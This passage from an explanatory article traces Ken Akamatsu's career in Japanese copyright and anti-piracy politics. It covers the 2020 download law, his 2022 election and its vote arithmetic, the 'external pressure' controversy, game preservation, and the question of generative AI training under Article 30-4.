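It tried again with a new panel of experts, and both houses passed a revised law unanimously on 5 June 2020. The law still covers all types of work, but downloaders break it only if they know that the upload is illegal. Those who fail to realise this don't break it, even if they are grossly negligent. The law exempts minor extracts, such as a few panels from a long manga, and downloads that do no unreasonable harm because of special circumstances. It also exempts downloads of parodies and other fan works that the original author hasn't authorised, but not of unauthorised translations. Criminal penalties apply only to people who repeatedly download works that are normally sold, and prosecutors need a complaint to bring charges.

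The Cartoonists Association and the publishers' joint public relations centre welcomed the law the same day as a balanced measure that would not unduly intimidate honest users. Akamatsu and the association had wanted the law, but with exceptions, which they won. Yamada's campaign slides credit Akamatsu with preventing a ban on screenshots, which again overstates the result. A screenshot of one panel is probably safe, but someone who captures a whole pirated volume page by page has still copied it.

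Yamada, who had joined the LDP and returned to the upper house in 2019, could do more to shape the bill's details. According to his office, he was secretary-general of the party subcommittee that worked through the bill with the agency at more than ten meetings. The scholars had supplied the main legal argument. The association's objection probably mattered most in 2019, when it helped stop the original bill.

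### Before the Diet committee

In 2020 Akamatsu also appeared as an expert witness before the upper house's Committee on Education, Culture and Science, which deals with copyright bills. He told legislators that year that creative freedom was Japan's advantage over other countries, and that Japan should avoid regulating its works by foreign standards.

A publisher can withhold or edit a manga title for a particular foreign market without changing the Japanese edition. That is a reply to the objection that manga is now an export, so companies selling it abroad have to follow the law there, and an app store or streaming service may prefer one set of rules for every country. Akamatsu's argument is most persuasive when a foreign company's rules decide what people in Japan can buy from each other, as Manga Library Z's operators later feared. It is less persuasive against Japanese critics of the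 same material, because they are not applying a foreign standard.

His appearance let the committee hear manga artists' views, but it is unlikely to have changed many votes. The download law, the main copyright measure of that session, passed without opposition.

### Stronger enforcement, but no blocking

The download law did little about sites like Mangamura, where people read manga in a browser without saving it, because reading pirated pages that way remained legal. In March 2021 the ten largest pirate sites received about 230 million visits in total, more than double Mangamura's monthly visits at its peak.

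Akamatsu (2021) opposed making internet providers block pirate sites, in a presentation to a communications ministry panel that November on behalf of the Cartoonists Association. He admitted the appeal of blocking, which is quick and works even when nobody can find a site's operator. But a provider has to check which sites its customers are trying to visit before it can block any of them, and he thought this threatened the privacy of communications that Japan's constitution protects. He was uneasy about the government doing that in the name of manga artists' rights.

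He was much tougher on the people who ran the sites. He wanted police forces to cooperate across borders, with manga artists explaining to foreign police why the cases mattered. He also wanted copyright holders to share what they had learned about getting information from Cloudflare, an American company whose network many pirate sites use. In 2022 he argued that Japan's new Cyber Police Bureau should treat foreign piracy sites as serious cybercrime. He had already targeted Mangamura's income by suing advertising agencies that placed ads on the site, and won damages in the Tokyo District Court in December 2021.

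Besides enforcement, he suggested teaching copyright in primary and middle schools. He also praised Shueisha's MANGA Plus, which publishes new chapters abroad for free, in several languages, at the same time as in Japan. He thought the state might subsidise services like it, reasoning much as he had with J-Comi that readers who can get the real thing immediately have little reason to look for a pirated copy.

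## How did Akamatsu win his seat in 2022, and what has he done with it?

By 2021 Akamatsu had spent ten years lobbying politicians over bills. On 16 December that year he announced that he would run for the House of Councillors the following summer, and six days later the LDP put him on its national list. He won on 10 July 2022 with more personal votes than any other candidate in the country. Because of how the voting system works, the LDP would probably have won just as many seats without those votes.

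### The national proportional block

Voters choose some members of the House of Councillors in local districts, most of them single prefectures. The rest come from a national proportional block, which fills 50 seats at each election. Each voter gets a separate ballot for the block and writes the name of either a party or one candidate on it. The LDP told supporters in its 2022 election bulletin they could do either.

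Both kinds of vote count towards the party's total. In 2022 about 13.7 million people wrote "LDP" or its equivalent and another 4.5 million wrote the name of an LDP candidate, which gave the party 18.26 million votes. These figures come from the official results published by the city of Niihama.

Officials then divide each party's total by one, two, three and so on, and award seats to the 50 highest results. The LDP won the first seat with 18.26 million votes. Half of that, 9.13 million, was more than the 7.85 million for Nippon Ishin, an opposition party, so the LDP also took the second seat and Ishin took the third. The LDP won 18 seats in total.

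A party's seats go to its candidates with the most personal votes, except that a party can use "special slots" to place chosen candidates at the top of its list regardless of their votes. The LDP used two in 2022, and personal votes decided its other 16 seats. The last of these seats went to a candidate with 118,710 votes, and the next candidate missed out with 118,223. Akamatsu received 528,053 and would still have won with a quarter of them.

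The number of personal votes a candidate needs to win therefore varies by party. According to Jiji Press' *自民最多34.4% 比例得票率 野党第1党、立民から維新に* (2022), a news report on the results, an Ishin candidate won with about 33,000 votes, while a Democratic Party for the People candidate lost with about 159,000.

### Yamada's offer and the campaign

Tarō Yamada had been asking Akamatsu to run for years. According to Anime Corner's *Manga Author Ken Akamatsu Wins Elections*, Akamatsu told the magazine *Bunshun* that Yamada was one of very few members of parliament who really worked for creators, and that it was dangerous for Yamada to be alone in the party. Akamatsu agreed to run when *UQ Holder!* was almost finished. Earlier in 2021, he had become supreme adviser to Yamada's campaign group, the Association to Protect Freedom of Expression.

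Japanese election law forbids candidates to ask for votes before the official campaign, which began on 22 June. They can still give speeches about politics, and by April Akamatsu and Yamada were giving them together in Akihabara, the Tokyo district known for its anime, game and electronics shops. Akamatsu had his election office there. He campaigned in person in all 47 prefectures. In the LDP bulletin he promised to be a bridge between creators and politics, and to revive the economy through entertainment.

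Many of the other LDP candidates represented a profession. Hideharu Hasegawa was an adviser to the national association of postmasters, and another candidate was vice-president of a pharmacists' political federation. Groups like these can ask their members to write a particular candidate's name on the ballot. Akamatsu said after the election that it had been a tough fight without a supporting organisation.

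In Niihama, Hasegawa won 1,077 votes and Akamatsu only 316, which put him fourth among the LDP's candidates there, but nationally Akamatsu beat Hasegawa by more than 110,000 votes. One city proves little, but this is what one would expect if the postmasters had members everywhere and manga fans were concentrated in other places.

However, Akamatsu had Yamada's supporters. Yamada had won about 540,000 personal votes in 2019 and was not up for election in 2022, because members serve six years. Akamatsu won only about 12,000 fewer. The ballot is secret, so nobody can tell how many people voted for both men, but the similar totals suggest that Akamatsu inherited many of the people who already voted for free expression in manga and games. His fame as an artist may therefore have mattered less than it seemed.

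### "External pressure"

The best-known dispute of the campaign was over *Tawawa on Monday*, a Kodansha manga whose characters include a schoolgirl with very large breasts. In April 2022 the business newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* ran a full-page advertisement for it. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, protested and asked the newspaper to revise its advertising standards. Akamatsu called the protest "a typical external pressure" and said people had to resist it to protect freedom of expression.

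UN Women had a reasonable case. Unlike people who buy the manga, the newspaper's readers had not chosen to see the advertisement. The newspaper also belonged to an alliance organised by UN Women, whose members promise to avoid harmful stereotypes in advertising, so the complaint was about a commitment it had made voluntarily. UN Women did not ask for a ban on the manga and had no power to impose one.

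Akamatsu worried that, even without a ban, a newspaper or publisher could drop something legal because an argument over it was bad for business, leaving the artist with nowhere to appeal. He wanted companies and officials to consider demands to drop such work rationally instead of giving in to outside pressure.

Loo noted that "external" did not have to mean foreign. Akamatsu's example from Japan was the removal of police road-safety videos featuring Tojou Linka, a performer who appears as an animated character. Police in Chiba prefecture took the videos down in 2021 after a group of feminist local politicians objected to the character's appearance.

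This makes his position more consistent, since he was not simply objecting to foreigners, but it also makes "external pressure" a very broad term. Local politicians who complain about a police video are taking part in ordinary public debate, as Akamatsu was when he complained about copyright bills. His advice to judge a demand on its merits is sensible, but calling the demand "pressure" doesn't help anyone do that.

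### Was it a record?

Akamatsu's official total was 528,053 votes, which all accounts agree was the highest personal vote of 2022. The runner-up, Komeito's Shinji Takeuchi, had 437,228. Akamatsu rounded his own total up to 530,000, and Book and Film Globe's *From Manga to Politics* gave it as 528,029.

Akamatsu's total was not a record, though people sometimes call it one. Yamada received more in 2019, with 540,000 votes. In that year's election Tarō Yamamoto, leader of the small left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi, received about 990,000 personal votes, nearly twice Akamatsu's total. Yamamoto still lost, because his party won only two seats and had promised both to candidates in special slots. In 2001 the television commentator Yōichi Masuzoe received almost 1.6 million votes for the LDP. Akamatsu was the first manga artist to sit in the Diet, although novelists had sat there before him.

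His votes also helped the LDP less than the headlines implied. If everyone who voted for him had stayed home, the party would have had about 17.7 million votes. Divided by 18, that is about 985,000, still enough to win its 18th seat. His seat would have gone to another LDP candidate. The party could not have known this beforehand, and a candidate who brings in half a million votes is worth having in a closer election.

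### Criticism of his candidacy

Akamatsu had joined the LDP, the party behind several of the proposals he had fought. The LDP and its partners had drafted the 2013 child pornography bill with its clause on manga, and an LDP government had prepared the first version of the download law. In *From Manga to Politics*, William Schwartz also found his choice of party a little odd because he held the LDP responsible for economic changes that had made it harder for young men to start families. He thought many of them had turned to manga as a substitute.

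Schwartz also offered the explanation that Akamatsu wanted to see new bills early enough to protect other artists. This fits how LDP governments make law. Party committees examine a bill before the cabinet sends it to the Diet, so party members can object while the wording can still change. Akamatsu had presented the Cartoonists Association's case to one of those committees as a guest in 2019, and as a member he could take part in the discussion. Yamada's work on the revised download law had shown how useful that was.

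LDP membership also limits how Akamatsu can vote, because the party normally expects its members to support its position once it has decided on one. People who supported him because of manga therefore also got an LDP vote on defence, taxes and everything else.

The 2022 results cast doubt on Schwartz's view that Akamatsu had a decent chance of winning with a party of his own. The last of the block's fifty seats went to a result of about 967,000, so a new party would have needed more votes than that to win even one seat. Akamatsu received little more than half as many. Yamada had tried something similar in 2016, when about 290,000 people voted for him as a candidate of a small party that won no seats. For a politician with this group of supporters, joining a large party was the practical choice, and the LDP was the large party in power.

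Critics also objected to the work he wanted to protect. Schwartz wrote that much of it "could reasonably be described as borderline child pornography". Critics who hold this view see "freedom of expression" as a respectable name for a campaign to keep selling sexual pictures of minors.

Opponents of the 2013 bill had distinguished drawings from photographs of real children, but that distinction doesn't answer the concern that such drawings encourage adults to see children sexually. During the campaign, Akamatsu mostly argued about who was demanding regulation and whether it was rational, which left that concern largely unanswered. Schwartz did not expect much controversy. He thought few people outside the fan base would notice the most questionable manga, and called Akamatsu "the most boring celebrity candidate we're ever likely to see".

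### Old games and manga diplomacy

Within days of winning, Akamatsu promised legislation to keep old video games playable, and one of his first projects was a task force on how the law might allow it. The problem resembles the one that led him to found J-Comi. Companies stop selling a game, collectors end up with the remaining copies, and the public can no longer use it. Schwartz noted that some collectors refuse to copy the data from rare games, so a game could be lost for good if its disk or cartridge is damaged. Akamatsu wanted digital libraries to be able to preserve old games.

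Games are harder to preserve than manga, however. People can read a scanned page on any screen, but a game needs either the original console, which will eventually break, or an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Even if a library keeps a cartridge in good condition, visitors may therefore be unable to play it. Copying the data is reproduction under copyright law, and letting the public play the game online requires further rights. J-Comi could usually ask a single author for permission, but different companies may own a game's program, music and characters.

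A 2023 revision of the Copyright Act could help with some abandoned works. It lets people pay compensation to use a work for a limited time if its owner has not made clear whether others may use it and doesn't reply to enquiries. The revision was a government measure that covers far more than games, and it doesn't help when a game's owner replies and refuses permission.

Akamatsu has also pursued what he calls "manga diplomacy", using the popularity of manga abroad to improve Japan's relations with other countries. Tarō Asō, a manga enthusiast who later became prime minister, pursued a similar idea in 2007 when, as foreign minister, he established an international manga award. Akamatsu can also draw on his experience as a working artist, and foreign officials may have read his books. He also argues that making better use of its intellectual property would greatly benefit Japan's economy.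 The effects of manga diplomacy are hard to measure, because a friendly meeting about manga may not lead to anything else.

### In government

On 13 November 2024 Akamatsu became a parliamentary vice-minister at both the education ministry and the Reconstruction Agency, which oversees recovery from the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident. The post is the lowest of the three political ranks in a Japanese ministry, below minister and state minister. He said the job felt right. It also put him in the education ministry, whose copyright proposals he used to criticise. He held both posts until Shigeru Ishiba's government ended in October 2025.

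Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet brought Akamatsu back on 18 September 2026, this time as a vice-minister at the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Office. Yamada had held the same two posts in early 2022, while Akamatsu was preparing for the election. Yamada's office explained at the time that, by law, a vice-minister at the Digital Agency assists the digital minister, takes part in particular policies and plans, and handles political business. The minister decides which areas each vice-minister covers, so the title alone gives little indication of how much influence Akamatsu has.

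The Digital Agency has become more important. In July 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that a new council, staffed by the agency, would direct the use of AI and digital technology across government and society. At the council's first meeting on 22 October, the chief cabinet secretary asked the digital minister to review Japan's AI law and related legislation and to strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute. He also wanted a description by the end of the year of how AI should change administration, industry and daily life by 2030.

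### Generative AI and copyright

For artists, the most important rule on AI is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018. It lets people use a work without permission if they do not intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. They may use only as much as they need, and must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. A company can usually copy millions of drawings to train a model, because it copies them for analysis and not for anyone to read as manga. In Diet questions from March 2023, Yamada said the reasoning in 2018 was that deep learning does not normally harm copyright holders. That is harder to believe now that image generators can produce finished illustrations in seconds and compete with the artists whose work trained them.

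The limits of the article are less clear. In December 2023 the Agency for Cultural Affairs was asking whether the article covers further training a model on particular works so that it will reproduce them. It also asked about developers who train on pirated copies, or who get around technical measures that artists use to keep their work out of training data. An advisory subcommittee set out its views in *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024) ("On the approach to AI and copyright"), but the document has no legal force, and the subcommittee expected to revise it as courts decided cases. Performers were worried too, and the Japan Actors Union asked political parties whether the law should change. Komeito's *生成AI についての公開質問状に対する回答について* (2024) pointed to the European Union, where copyright holders can exclude their work from commercial training. Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, promised further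 discussion but no amendment.

It is hard to predict from Akamatsu's earlier campaigns what he would change in Article 30-4, because they include support for both sides. He defended fans who drew on other people's work without permission, and he opposed broad copyright rules that could catch harmless uses. But he also thought that authors should be paid when others distribute their books, and he created the Doujin Mark to let them say in advance what they would allow. A rule that let artists refuse AI training would similarly let them say in advance what they would not allow. Any such change would normally begin at the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is part of the ministry he left in 2025.
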